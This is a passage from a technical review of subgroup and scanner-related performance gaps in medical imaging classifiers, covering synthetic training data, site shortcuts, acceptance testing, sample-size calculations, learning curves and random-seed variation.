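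The order of training mattered. When the team mixed the same generated and real images in one stage, average AUROC rose by only 2.7%. The experiment can't show how much of the narrower gap came from balancing the groups, because the model with generated images also had far more training on chest X-rays than the baseline. The team did not test an equally large generated set with the original mix of patients. The classifier was a CNN, so the size of the benefit for a ViT is also unknown.

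*FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested another generator on skin photographs, chest X-rays and brain MRI. It reports fairness improvements of 95.9%, 80.0% and 35.2%, with accuracy similar to models trained on the original data. These figures combine several measures, so they can't be compared directly with the 19.3% reduction in the underdiagnosis gap. One of the measures is demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives each group a particular result. If one group has more disease, equal rates don't show that the model serves both groups equally well.

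### When the generator is under-trained too

Generated images add no new patients to the training data. RoentGen-v2 produced about 98,000 X-rays labelled as showing Asian patients, but it had learned from only 2,452 real X-rays of Asian patients. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) call this the "imbalanced generator problem" in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*. In their MIMIC-CXR training data, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race had 47 to 92 images each, from 26 to 48 patients. Some combinations had no images of certain diseases.

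With so few patients, a generator could produce near-copies of the same people, or miss some of the ways a disease appears in that group. It could also combine the group's general appearance with signs of disease learned from other patients. Li and colleagues give the example of psoriasis, which often looks greyish or violet on dark skin but salmon pink on light skin. A generator trained mostly on images of light skin might put pink patches on dark skin, and a classifier trained on those images would learn the wrong colour for the disease.

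Automatic checks may not catch such errors. The filter for RoentGen-v2 checked each image against the requested age, sex and race but not the requested disease, so an X-ray with the wrong findings could pass. Even after repeated attempts, 9.4% of requests failed, nearly all on the race check, and the generator produced fewer usable images of Asian patients than of any other group. On MIMIC-CXR, Asian women were also the only one of the eight sex and race groups whose AUROC did not improve significantly. A poor generator or a small number of test patients could explain this.

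Ibrahim and colleagues' generator, CompDiff, learns separate representations of age, sex and race and combines them. In principle, it can learn from images of older patients, women and Asian patients, then generate images of older Asian women. The researchers removed 16 such combinations from the training data and compared generated images with real ones from those groups. They used Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features a neural network extracts. By this measure, CompDiff's images were closer to the real ones than RoentGen-v2's for all 16 combinations.

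This is encouraging evidence that a generator can extend to groups it was not trained on. However, a low distance from real images doesn't guarantee that the generated images show signs of disease correctly, and checking a generator requires real images of the group. In a wider comparison, the researchers could not tell the generators apart for combinations with fewer than 20 real images, where generated images would be most useful.

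### Too few images, harder images or wrong labels?

Before collecting more images, a developer can test whether a group has too few by removing some of its training images and retraining. In the invented example from the learning-curve formula, 1,000 of the 10,000 training images come from Group B, which has an error floor of 8%. Removing half of Group B's images should raise its error from 15.3% to about 18.0%. If the error barely changes in such a test, adding more images of the same kind would probably not help much.

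A flat result is less trustworthy when the exponent is small. With an exponent of ½, as in the example, halving a group's images raises the part of the error caused by having too few of them by 41%. With the exponent of 0.20 that Rolf and colleagues fitted for older patients' skin images, that part rises by only 15%, which noise could hide if there are only a few runs. The developer therefore needs several runs at each size and should also try removing more than half of the group's images.

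A flat curve may also reflect poor training. Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez guess that more than half of reported biases come from models that don't work very well, though they label this guess "highly unscientific". In their example, a model for detecting fluid in the lungs had very different error rates for men and women at the same threshold. Training it with rotated, stretched and otherwise altered copies of the images made the rates very similar without adding any patients.

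If more images and better training don't help, the next step is to look for a shortcut. Olesen and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found the chest-drain shortcut in models for both CXR-14 and CheXpert. According to the 2025 tutorial, the sex gap in AUROC disappeared when researchers made drains equally common among the men and women in a CheXpert test set. In such a case, the developer needs more X-rays of untreated pneumothorax from both sexes, since simply adding X-rays of women could add more images with drains.

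Some groups' scans may be inherently harder to read. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast tissue can hide part of the lungs on an X-ray, making it harder for radiologists to read too. If this caused the sex gap, removing the affected area should narrow the gap, and the gap should be similar across hospitals. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of each X-ray, and the gap remained. That result and the gap's reversal between datasets are evidence against breast tissue as the main cause. Where scans do contain less information for one group, a different type of scan or additional clinical data is more likely to help than more images of the same type.

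Labelling errors can also make a group seem to have too few images, because random errors slow learning and the group then needs more images to reach the same accuracy. Weng and colleagues found signs of many errors in the "no finding" labels. When a patient had several X-rays, choosing one labelled with the disease instead of a random one considerably improved test results in both datasets, probably because it avoided some ill patients mislabelled as healthy.

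Systematic labelling errors in one group are more dangerous, because adding images with the same errors reinforces them. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (2025) describes an experiment that relabelled 25% of one group's ill patients as healthy. When the model could not easily tell the groups apart, performance did not fall significantly, because the model could learn the correct pattern from the other group. As the groups became easier to tell apart, performance on the mislabelled group fell further. Wrong labels may therefore do the most harm to the groups that depend most on their own images.

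The test labels may contain the same errors, so a good test score can't rule them out. A more reliable check is to have experts relabel a random sample of scans from each group, without seeing the original labels, and compare the groups' error rates. The corrected sample can also be used to set the decision threshold. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) found, in a study of breast density on mammograms, that subgroup performance differed notably depending on whether the threshold was set using correctly labelled images.

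## Do gaps also open between scanners and hospitals?

Subgroup gaps also occur between scanners and hospitals, and they were the main gaps the developers found in one large brain-imaging model. Every scanner and hospital leaves traces in its images. If one site supplies most of the ill patients, a model can use that site's traces as a shortcut for predicting illness. There is less evidence of this for transformers than for CNNs, and in several cases something other than the scanner could explain the gap.

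### The traces a scanner leaves

X-ray detectors differ in noise and sharpness, and each maker's software adjusts contrast differently. Portable X-ray machines usually send the beam through the chest from front to back, which makes the heart look larger than in the standard back-to-front view. In CT, a "sharp" reconstruction setting brings out edges but adds grain, while a "smooth" one reduces grain but blurs edges. Ordinary MRI has no fixed brightness scale, so the same tissue can have different values on two machines.

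Hospitals add their own traces to images, such as lettering, cropping and file compression. Hospitals also differ in their patients and labelling practices, so these traces can correlate with the labels in the training data (Bouaziz and Chebouba, 2026).

Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested how easily a network can recognise where a chest X-ray came from. They took 100,000 images from each of four public collections, converted them to the same size and file format, and trained networks to name the collection. They also repeated the test with most of the image removed. The scores below are average F1 in percent, and guessing would score about 25.

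| What the network received | ResNet50 (CNN) | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Image cropped to the lungs, top corners blacked out | 99.3 | 95.4 |
| Lungs and heart only | 99.0 | 91.6 |
| Filled outlines of the organs | 86.6 | 68.4 |
| Thin outlines of the organs | 88.6 | 61.3 |

Cropping out the lettering therefore doesn't hide an X-ray's origin. The CNN identified the right collection most of the time even from thin outlines, which contain no brightness or texture. The outlines may reflect differences in the patients' bodies or in how staff positioned them, so the test may measure more than the effect of the scanner. The ViT's lower scores don't make it safer, because a score of 95% is still high enough for it to use an X-ray's origin as a shortcut.

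A model can recognise a site without using it to diagnose disease. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that site information can be read from brain-MRI models even before pre-training, so a test that recovers the hospital from a model's features needs an untrained network for comparison. A more direct test changes the suspected shortcut and checks whether the diagnosis changes too. Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis* and list site among the possible shortcuts.

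### Two scanners and one disease

Suppose a hospital has two scanners. Scanner A is in a specialist ward, and 400 of its 500 training scans come from ill patients. Scanner B is in an outpatient clinic, and only 100 of its 500 training scans come from ill patients. Before the model uses any sign of disease, the odds of disease are 4 to 1 on Scanner A and 1 to 4 on Scanner B.

An under-trained model reads the disease poorly. It detects the sign in 75% of ill patients but also, wrongly, in 25% of healthy ones, so detecting the sign multiplies the odds by 75/25 = 3 and not detecting it divides them by 3. A better-trained model, with rates of 90% and 10%, multiplies or divides the odds by 9. If both models combine the sign with the scanner in the way that best fits the training data, they give these scores:

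| | Weak model, Scanner A | Weak model, Scanner B | Better model, Scanner A | Better model, Scanner B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the sign | 92% | 43% | 97% | 69% |
| Score without the sign | 57% | 8% | 31% | 3% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 0% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| AUROC within the scanner | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At a threshold of 50%, the weak model flags everyone on Scanner A and nobody on Scanner B. This is right for 80% of the training patients, compared with 75% if the model used only the sign, so ordinary training would favour the scanner shortcut. The better model's decisions follow the sign on both scanners. In this example, decisions switch from following the scanner to following the sign when the model reads the sign with 80% accuracy, because below that the scanner outweighs the sign.

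If a second hospital has the same two scanners and sends a similar mix of patients to each, and 20% of the patients are ill, the weak model misses every ill patient on Scanner B and raises a false alarm for every healthy patient on Scanner A. Its accuracy falls to 50%, while the better model's stays at 90%. The weak model's AUROC is the same on both scanners, so an audit that compared only AUROC would show no gap.

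### Device gaps in transformer models

The most relevant result for a large medical ViT comes from *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its model, Neuro-JEPA, is a three-dimensional ViT trained to predict the features of hidden regions in 1.55 million brain MRI scans. The scans came from 282,693 patients of one New York health system, NYU Langone. They were of three types: T1-weighted, which shows anatomy clearly; T2-weighted, which makes fluid bright; and FLAIR, which suppresses the signal from free fluid so that swelling and other damage stand out.

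The team kept the network frozen, trained small classifiers for cancer, hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain), swelling and dementia, and compared AUROC by age, sex, race and scanner maker. Performance was broadly similar across most groups. The main exceptions were between scanner makers on T2-weighted and FLAIR scans. The team shows these gaps only in a chart.

Most of the pre-training scans came from Siemens machines. Huang and colleagues say this pattern fits the gaps, which they attribute to realistic differences in the data "rather than systematic model failure". Whatever the cause, patients at a hospital with another maker's scanner would get less accurate readings. The explanation is also untested, since the team didn't rebalance the pre-training data by maker. A shortage of other makers' scans doesn't by itself explain why T1-weighted scans had no comparable gap. Patients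 may also differ between machines, for instance if one scanner handles most of the emergencies.

Huang and colleagues pre-trained versions of the model on 10%, 30% and 100% of the data and found that average performance rose with each increase. These versions could help test whether under-training caused the gap between scanners. If the cause was too few scans from other makers, the gap should be wider in the 10% version, but the published scaling results are averages without a breakdown by scanner.

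Neuro-JEPA's results at other hospitals are mixed. Its lead over a rival model was larger at NYU than at Massachusetts General Hospital, which the researchers take as a sign that pre-training in one health system has limits. But the tests at the two hospitals also covered different conditions and used labels from different sources. When the researchers fine-tuned Neuro-JEPA on one group of patients and tested it on another with the same diagnosis, most results held up well.

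In a second transformer study, *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) trained MobileViT, a small hybrid of a CNN and a transformer, to detect COVID-19 on CT scans from four centres. Their best version had an F1 of 0.92 or higher at three centres but only 0.49 at the fourth. They suggest that the fourth centre used a different scanner, reconstruction setting or protocol, but the gap may have little to do with scanners.

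Another possible cause of the fourth centre's score is a shortage of patients with COVID-19 to test on. Each centre's score is the average of two F1 scores, one for patients with COVID-19 and one for patients without it. At the fourth centre the first was close to zero, so the second must have been about 0.98. With an F1 that high, the model can have misclassified at most about 4% of the scans, including every case of COVID-19 it missed. If it missed them all, patients with COVID-19 made up at most about 4% of that centre's validation scans, and there may have been none.

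Other types of imaging have device problems too, though the evidence isn't specific to transformers. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses* describes a kidney MRI model that did worse on other makers' scanners than on GE's. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) reports bias from traces that devices leave in images in photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique that uses light to make tissue emit sound.

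### What pooling hospitals can hide

Training on scans from many hospitals to close these gaps often raises the average score, but the average can hide a shortcut. In the two-scanner example, the weak model's AUROC is 0.75 on each scanner but 0.88 when the training hospital pools its scans. The pooled figure includes pairs of an ill patient on Scanner A and a healthy patient on Scanner B, and the model ranks all of those pairs correctly just by recognising the scanner. At the second hospital, where scanner and disease are unrelated, the pooled AUROC falls to 0.63.

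Mammography is a real example of uneven pooling. In *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography*, Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues (2025) gathered ten datasets from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. They trained linear classifiers on top of several frozen foundation models, using either one dataset at a time or all ten together. The two tasks were classifying scans as healthy, benign or malignant and grading breast density.

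The table gives results for MammoCLIP, a CNN pre-trained on mammograms, and DINOv2, a ViT pre-trained on general images. Scores are average F1 across datasets, and the figures after ± are standard deviations between datasets.

| Training and test data | MammoCLIP, diagnosis | DINOv2, diagnosis | MammoCLIP, density | DINOv2, density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset, tested on the same one | 0.73 ± 0.11 | 0.62 ± 0.12 | 0.53 ± 0.19 | 0.50 ± 0.13 |
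| One dataset, tested on the others | 0.32 ± 0.11 | 0.32 ± 0.10 | 0.42 ± 0.08 | 0.40 ± 0.07 |
| All datasets together | 0.65 ± 0.14 | 0.57 ± 0.16 | 0.59 ± 0.17 | 0.51 ± 0.15 |
| All datasets, with GroupDRO | 0.57 ± 0.14 | 0.54 ± 0.16 | 0.66 ± 0.08 | 0.56 ± 0.08 |
| All datasets, with DANN | 0.54 ± 0.14 | 0.47 ± 0.07 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.48 ± 0.11 |

Classifiers trained on one dataset did far worse on the others, especially at diagnosis. Training on pooled datasets recovered most of the lost performance, but scores still varied widely between datasets. MammoCLIP's features clustered tightly by dataset, and Germani and colleagues suspect that the single-dataset classifiers had overfitted to these differences.

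The mix of diagnoses would have made such a shortcut useful. The Chinese dataset had 1,640 malignant scans and 1,102 benign ones, while the Lebanese dataset had 2 malignant and 1,993 benign. A pooled classifier that recognised Lebanese images could label them all benign without using any sign in the breast, and be wrong on only 2 of 1,995 scans. Scoring the Lebanese dataset separately wouldn't expose the problem, because it contains only two cancers. The experiment doesn't establish that the classifiers worked this way, but a good pooled score doesn't rule it out.

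The team then tried several corrections, including GroupDRO, which gives more weight during training to the datasets on which the model does worst. It improved density grading and roughly halved the variation between datasets, but it lowered the diagnosis scores. Another method, DANN, trains the network so that a second network can't tell which dataset an image came from. With MammoCLIP, it lowered the diagnosis score from 0.65 to 0.54, and the features still carried more information about the dataset than about the diagnosis. Bouaziz and Chebouba also had only partial success with this kind of adversarial training, which cut the accuracy of a probe for site information from 89% to 78%.

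Where site and disease are closely linked, removing all trace of the site can also remove part of the disease signal. In the two-scanner example, adjusting both scanners' images to have the same average would partly erase the difference between ill and healthy patients, since most of the ill patients were scanned on Scanner A. Adding data from another source can also shift the training data enough to lower performance, which Roy, Enam and colleagues (2026) describe as a "Data Addition Dilemma". It is safer to collect images of both ill and healthy patients from every scanner.

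### Corrections that failed at other hospitals

Even when a correction closes a gap at the original hospital, the gap may reopen at another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of this. The team trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR, using every combination of four diagnostic tasks, four patient attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. Every model was a DenseNet-121, a CNN pre-trained on ImageNet. The attributes were age, race, sex, and sex combined with race, so the experiment shows how gaps between patient groups change from one hospital to another, but provides little evidence about gaps between scanners.

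For each task, the team compared underdiagnosis rates between two groups of patients. Ordinary training left gaps of up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Models whose features revealed more about a patient's group tended to have wider gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for "no finding" and age.

The other five methods were resampling the training images, GroupDRO, two adversarial methods including DANN, and averaging the model's weights over the course of training. For an enlarged heart on MIMIC-CXR, ordinary models had a gap of about 20 points between the two age groups. The best of the five methods, including GroupDRO and DANN, could close this gap with little change in AUROC. But for "no finding", models with narrower gaps in missed disease had wider gaps in calibration, which is how closely a model's scores match the real frequency of disease.

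The team then tested the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC on MIMIC-CXR generally had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but models with narrower fairness gaps on MIMIC-CXR didn't consistently have narrower gaps elsewhere. The correlation between the two gaps varied across the 16 combinations of task and attribute. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, meaning that models with narrower gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have wider ones elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three more were between 0 and 0.5.

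Simple arithmetic explains how a fair model can become unfair:

new gap = old gap + (change in one group's error − change in the other group's error)

One model trained on CheXpert had almost no sex gap in underdiagnosis on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 points for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. The developer could not have found this by testing on CheXpert alone.

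Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a model before it leaves the original hospital. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, choosing the model whose features contained the least information about patients' groups led to narrower gaps than choosing the model with the narrowest gap at the original hospital. DANN did best among the training methods. The reported P values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, are much smaller than 42 comparisons could produce, probably because 1,000 resamples of the same results were treated as separate observations. The ranking may well be right, but it is less certain than those P values suggest.

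Yang and colleagues' rule may not hold for ViTs either. In the RAD-DINO experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the features that encoded race most weakly produced the largest gaps, perhaps because they were poor features in general. Yang and colleagues guarded against this by considering only models with satisfactory overall performance, and anyone using their rule should do the same.

### Testing the model where it will be used

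A hospital therefore can't rely on a developer's results from elsewhere. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a systematic review, found that sensitivity stayed above 85% in most outside tests, but models lost up to 24% of specificity. This can happen when a model gives higher scores to all of a new site's scans, so the old threshold flags more healthy patients. The review concludes that local testing is essential before clinical use. Acceptance testing, the check a hospital makes before putting a model into service, can have two stages, and the hospital should break down the results of both by device.

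The first stage uses a sample of the hospital's own past scans. Staff select the scans before they see any of the model's outputs, and include every type of machine and view that the model will encounter. If a disease is rare, they can add extra patients with it from each device, as long as they don't treat the sample's disease rate as the hospital's own. They also need to check that none of these patients appeared in the developer's training data. Huang and colleagues kept each patient's scans together in either the training data or the test data, because a model can recognise individual patients by their anatomy.

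The hospital then runs the exact version of the model it plans to use, with the same image processing and threshold. The threshold matters because Yang and colleagues chose a new one for each dataset, whereas a hospital that installs a finished product may have to use the supplier's. The hospital should compare the model's answers with a reliable diagnosis, such as a biopsy or a reading by an expert who hasn't seen the output.

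For each scanner, staff should report the number of ill and healthy patients, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC. A scanner with very few ill patients needs more cases before anyone draws a conclusion about it. In the two-scanner example, equal AUROCs but very different sensitivities would show that the scores had shifted between machines. A threshold of 70% on Scanner A and 30% on Scanner B would bring sensitivity and specificity to 75% on both. Separate thresholds don't improve the weak model's ability to tell ill patients from healthy ones, so if 75% is too low, the hospital needs a different model.

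A gap between devices may also come from differences between their patients. Hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, and these patients' images would be harder to read on any machine. Comparing patients from the same ward with similar severity helps separate the effect of the device from that of the patients. Comparing scans of the same patients taken on both machines within a short time is better still, but few hospitals have many such pairs. Until the hospital knows the cause, it can leave the model switched off for the affected device.

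The second stage is a silent trial, in which the model processes new scans as they arrive and the hospital stores the outputs without showing them to clinicians. The outputs therefore can't affect patient care or the diagnoses that staff later use to judge the model. A silent trial can catch problems that a curated retrospective sample misses, such as side views sent to a model built for frontal ones, or a software update that changes the contrast of images from one manufacturer's scanners.

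Staff should count the scans that the model fails to process as well as those it gets wrong. Suppose the model rejects 2% of scans from one machine and 15% from another. If the hospital calculates accuracy only on the scans it processed, the model can look equally accurate on both machines, even though many patients scanned on the second got no result.

The trial has to last until final diagnoses are available and each device has imaged enough ill patients. It can't show how clinicians will respond to the model's advice, since they never see it. Yang and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor overall and subgroup performance once a model is in use. A new scanner, or a major change to an old one's software or settings, is a good reason to repeat the test for that device.

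## How can developers check that a model has had enough data and training?

Developers can count the ill patients in each group. They can also retrain the model on less data and with different random seeds, comparing the groups' scores each time. Counting takes only a spreadsheet, but most of the other checks involve training the model several more times.

### Count the ill patients in each cell

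The developer first divides the patients by every combination of subgroup, device and diagnosis, then counts the people in each cell. Even a large dataset can leave some cells nearly empty. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have the disease, and 200 of those are women. If the hospital scanned 20 of these women on a second maker's machine, and a quarter of the 20 are over 75, the model has only five examples of ill women over 75 on that machine.

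Developers should count patients rather than images, since one patient can contribute dozens of X-rays. They should also count pre-training and fine-tuning data separately. Huang and colleagues could link their brain model's differences in performance between scanners to its pre-training only because they knew that most of the pre-training scans came from Siemens machines. A hospital that counted only its own fine-tuning scans would have missed this link.

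Next, the developer compares the cells with the patients the model will serve. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises this for test data, but it is just as useful for training data. In the paper's example, each slide scanner should account for the same share of images at every age, while diagnoses may vary with age. If one scanner produced most of the older patients' slides, a developer could not tell whether a performance gap came from age or from the scanner.

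### Is there a minimum number of patients?

Medical statisticians have formulas for the smallest dataset that can support a clinical prediction model, which typically estimates a patient's risk from a few measurements such as age and blood pressure. An older rule of thumb was to have ten patients with the outcome for each weight that the model learns for its predictors. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* warns that the number needed depends on the context.

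*A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes three criteria for a better sample size calculation. The dataset must be large enough to estimate the overall risk precisely, to limit overfitting of the predictors' effects, and to keep the model's fit on its training data close to its fit on new patients. For a model of diabetic foot ulcers with three parameters, an expected AUROC of 0.77 and an overall risk of 5.9%, the calculation gives a minimum of 453 people, including 27 with ulcers. A model of kidney injury with nine parameters needs at least 511 people, including 89 with the injury.

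Meeting these criteria doesn't guarantee precise predictions for every group. The team calculated that after training the kidney model on 795 people, the 95% interval around a patient's predicted risk would be on average 13 percentage points wide for White patients, 24 for Black patients and 35 for Asian patients. Interval width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so narrowing the Asian patients' intervals to 13 points would take about (35/13)² ≈ 7 times as many people, with the same mix of patients.

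These formulas are a poor fit for large networks. ViT-Base has 86 million weights, so ten events per weight would mean 860 million ill patients, yet a pre-trained ViT matched a CNN after training on about 2,560 retinal photographs. The formulas come closest to applying with linear probing, where the final classifier is often an ordinary logistic regression on the network's 768 features. At ten events per weight, that classifier would need about 7,700 ill patients. Fewer may be enough. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which five events per parameter sufficed when the predictors were weakly correlated and the training method penalised large weights.

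Researchers disagree about whether the regression formulas underestimate or overestimate the data that other kinds of machine learning need. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) warns that methods such as random forests may need substantially more data than the formulas suggest. *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data* found that less data was enough in all its examples. On a Canadian health survey, 100 people were enough, while the regression formula gave 3,667 and the paper's own method gave 855. All these results come from tables of health data rather than images, so they can't show whether the formulas are too low or too high for a ViT.

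*A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method meant to work for any type of model. The method simulates thousands of training runs at a chosen sample size and measures how far each resulting model falls short of an ideal one, including on measures of fairness. The paper demonstrates it on regression and random forests. To use it on a ViT, a developer would need realistic simulated scans and an enormous amount of computing time.

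One idea from this work does carry over to ViTs. A developer can require good performance either on average across possible training sets or with high probability. Statisticians call the second standard assurance. For example, a developer could draw ten training sets of the same size, train a model on each, and require the worst-served group to reach its target sensitivity in at least eight of the ten models. Shamsutdinova and colleagues expect the second standard to take more data for deep networks, because small changes in the training set can change their weights considerably.

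### Draw a learning curve for each group

Without a reliable formula for how much data is enough, a developer can measure how much each group benefits from more data. The developer draws random samples of, say, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 training images. Each larger sample includes the smaller ones, and all have the same mix of groups. The developer then trains a model on each sample, from the same starting weights, and measures each group's error on a fixed validation set of patients kept out of training.

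Every run needs enough passes through its images for the model to finish learning. Otherwise the curve mixes the effects of too little data and too little training, as in the Queiroz experiment on retinal photographs.

Suppose one group's error is 11.3% at 1,000 images, 9.5% at 2,000 and 8.2% at 4,000. The first doubling removed 1.8 points and the second removed 1.3, or 0.72 times as much. An exponent of ½ would give a ratio of 1/√2, or 0.71, so a good fit is

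error = 2/√n + 0.05

where n is the total number of training images. (One count is enough here because the mix of groups stays the same.) At 16,000 images, the formula predicts an error of 2/126.5 + 0.05, or about 6.6%. Four times as much data would therefore remove another 1.6 points, but no amount of similar data would bring the error below 5%.

The prediction is fragile because the curve has three unknowns (its height, exponent and floor) and is fitted to only three measurements. Such a curve will pass through almost any three falling values, so a close fit is no evidence that it is right. The table shows how the prediction changes if the last measurement changes by 0.3 percentage points, which is three patients in a validation group of 1,000.

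| Error at 4,000 images | Predicted error at 16,000 | Implied floor |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 5.2% | below zero |
| 8.2% | 6.6% | about 5% |
| 8.5% | 7.6% | about 7% |

With the first result, the developer would collect more images. With the last, more images would seem almost pointless.

The same problem occurs with real data. Rolf and colleagues used book reviews from two genres to test whether a small pilot sample could guide data collection. They drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 reviews, fitted the curves to each, and calculated the mix that should give the lowest error in whichever genre had the higher error. For a new training set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on the pilot. On average, the recommended mixes still gave a lower worst-group error than equal shares or the genres' natural shares. Alloula and colleagues also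 found that small changes in the data substantially changed the fit of such curves, and used straight lines instead.

A developer can guard against this by training on several random samples of each size and checking the curve against a size that was not used to fit it. In the invented example, the developer would train on 8,000 images and compare the result with the predicted 7.2% before paying for 16,000. The last doubling is useful even without a formula. Each doubling on this type of curve helps less than the one before, so going from 4,000 to 8,000 images should remove less than the 1.3 points removed by the previous doubling. If even 1.3 points would make no difference to patients, more of the same data is unlikely to be worth collecting.

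### Plot each group's error by training pass

A model may have enough images but too few passes through them. Developers commonly stop training when the average validation error stops falling, which can be too early for a small group. In the invented run below, Group A has begun to overfit slightly while Group B is still learning.

| Passes | Group A (90% of patients) | Group B (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
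| 10 | 8.0% | 20.0% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 8.2% | 18.0% | 9.2% |
| 30 | 8.4% | 16.0% | 9.2% |

A developer who looked only at the average would stop after 10 passes, and Group B would have four more errors per 100 patients than after 30 passes. Plotting the groups separately takes almost no extra work, because the model has already scored every validation patient.

The training schedule can also cause a flat curve. Developers usually make the weight updates smaller towards the end of a run, so every group's curve flattens whether or not the model could learn more. A fairer test is to train the model again from the start for longer, with the whole schedule stretched to match.

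Curves for small groups are also noisy. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* reports large changes in fairness from one pass through the training data to the next, long after overall performance had settled. The experiments used small networks, trained mainly to predict income from census data. Fairness scores varied widely between runs that saw the examples in different orders, even when the starting weights were the same. The scores rose and fell almost together across 50 runs that used the same order but different starting weights. The most recent examples strongly affected the scores, and under-represented groups were the most affected.

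A developer should therefore look for a trend over many passes, such as the steady fall for Group B above. If a developer picks the single pass with the narrowest gap, that gap may be narrow only because of the order in which the model happened to see the images.

### Retrain with different random seeds

If retraining the model with a different random seed gives the same average score but a different score for one group, the training data haven't determined how the model should treat that group.

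In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on data like the training data but behave differently on other data. They distinguish this from models learning a shortcut that improves predictions in the training data. Identically trained models should share the weakness caused by such a shortcut, whereas underspecification gives them different weaknesses.

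Researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a CNN to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting weights for fine-tuning. The copies' AUROCs varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set of 3,712 images. The difference was larger than the noise from a smaller test set would explain (P = 0.007). Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

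The team also trained ten copies of a CNN for skin conditions. The copies' accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain the variation for three of the four types tested. The exception was type IV, a fairly dark skin type with 798 test images (P = 0.03). With four tests, there is about an 11% chance of at least one P value that low even if the seed has no special effect on any skin type. The researchers call this result exploratory.

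Their tests on BERT, a transformer for text, showed that the pre-training seed matters too. They pre-trained five copies and fine-tuned each 20 times. When judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, all the models performed similarly, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. On a second task, models from the same pre-training run tended to have similar levels of gender bias. A hospital that downloads one foundation model and varies only the fine-tuning seed will therefore miss part of the variation.

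*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) measured how the random seed affects group fairness in speech recognition. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy fine-tuned a largely transformer-based model six times, each with a different seed. The six versions' word error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on speech like the training data. In a separate test, their error rates for Black speakers, the worst-served ethnic group, differed by 4.68 points. The usual 95% interval for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

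More training didn't reliably reduce the variation. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clear speech increased the seed's influence, as did making three passes through the data instead of one. Going from 460 hours of clear speech to 960 hours of more varied speech reduced it on most measures. Variety may therefore matter more than quantity, but the experiment meant to separate the two was inconclusive.

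Repeated runs let a developer calculate how large a difference between two models must be to stand out from seed variation. If σ is the standard deviation of a score across seeds and the developer trains each model k times, then

smallest clear difference = 1.96 × √2 × σ/√k ≈ 2.77σ/√k

For example, Khan and colleagues found that the race gap on chest X-rays was 0.53 points wider after 200 epochs of pre-training than after 800, but they reported only one run of each. That difference would be distinguishable from run-to-run variation only if σ, the standard deviation of the gap across repeated runs, were below 0.19 points (0.53/2.77). With four runs of each, σ could be up to 0.38 points.

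A few runs give only a rough estimate of σ. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true σ could be anywhere from about half to six times the value measured from three runs. With ten runs, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times. *Nanopath* (2026), a project on foundation models for tissue slides, trained models with two recipes and three seeds each. The models scored about 0.62 and 0.65 overall, with standard deviations of 0.0023 and 0.0004. The project combined the two standard deviations and counted only improvements of more than 0.004 as reliable. That threshold applies to average scores, and a small group's score would probably need a higher one.

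When repeated training runs are impractical, developers may be able to measure the variation between late passes in one run instead. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* proposes this because the order of the data caused most of the variation both between runs and between passes. But its models trained for 300 passes and were measured over the last 200. Fine-tuning a ViT may take only a few dozen passes, with shrinking updates towards the end, so this method could make the model look more stable than it is.

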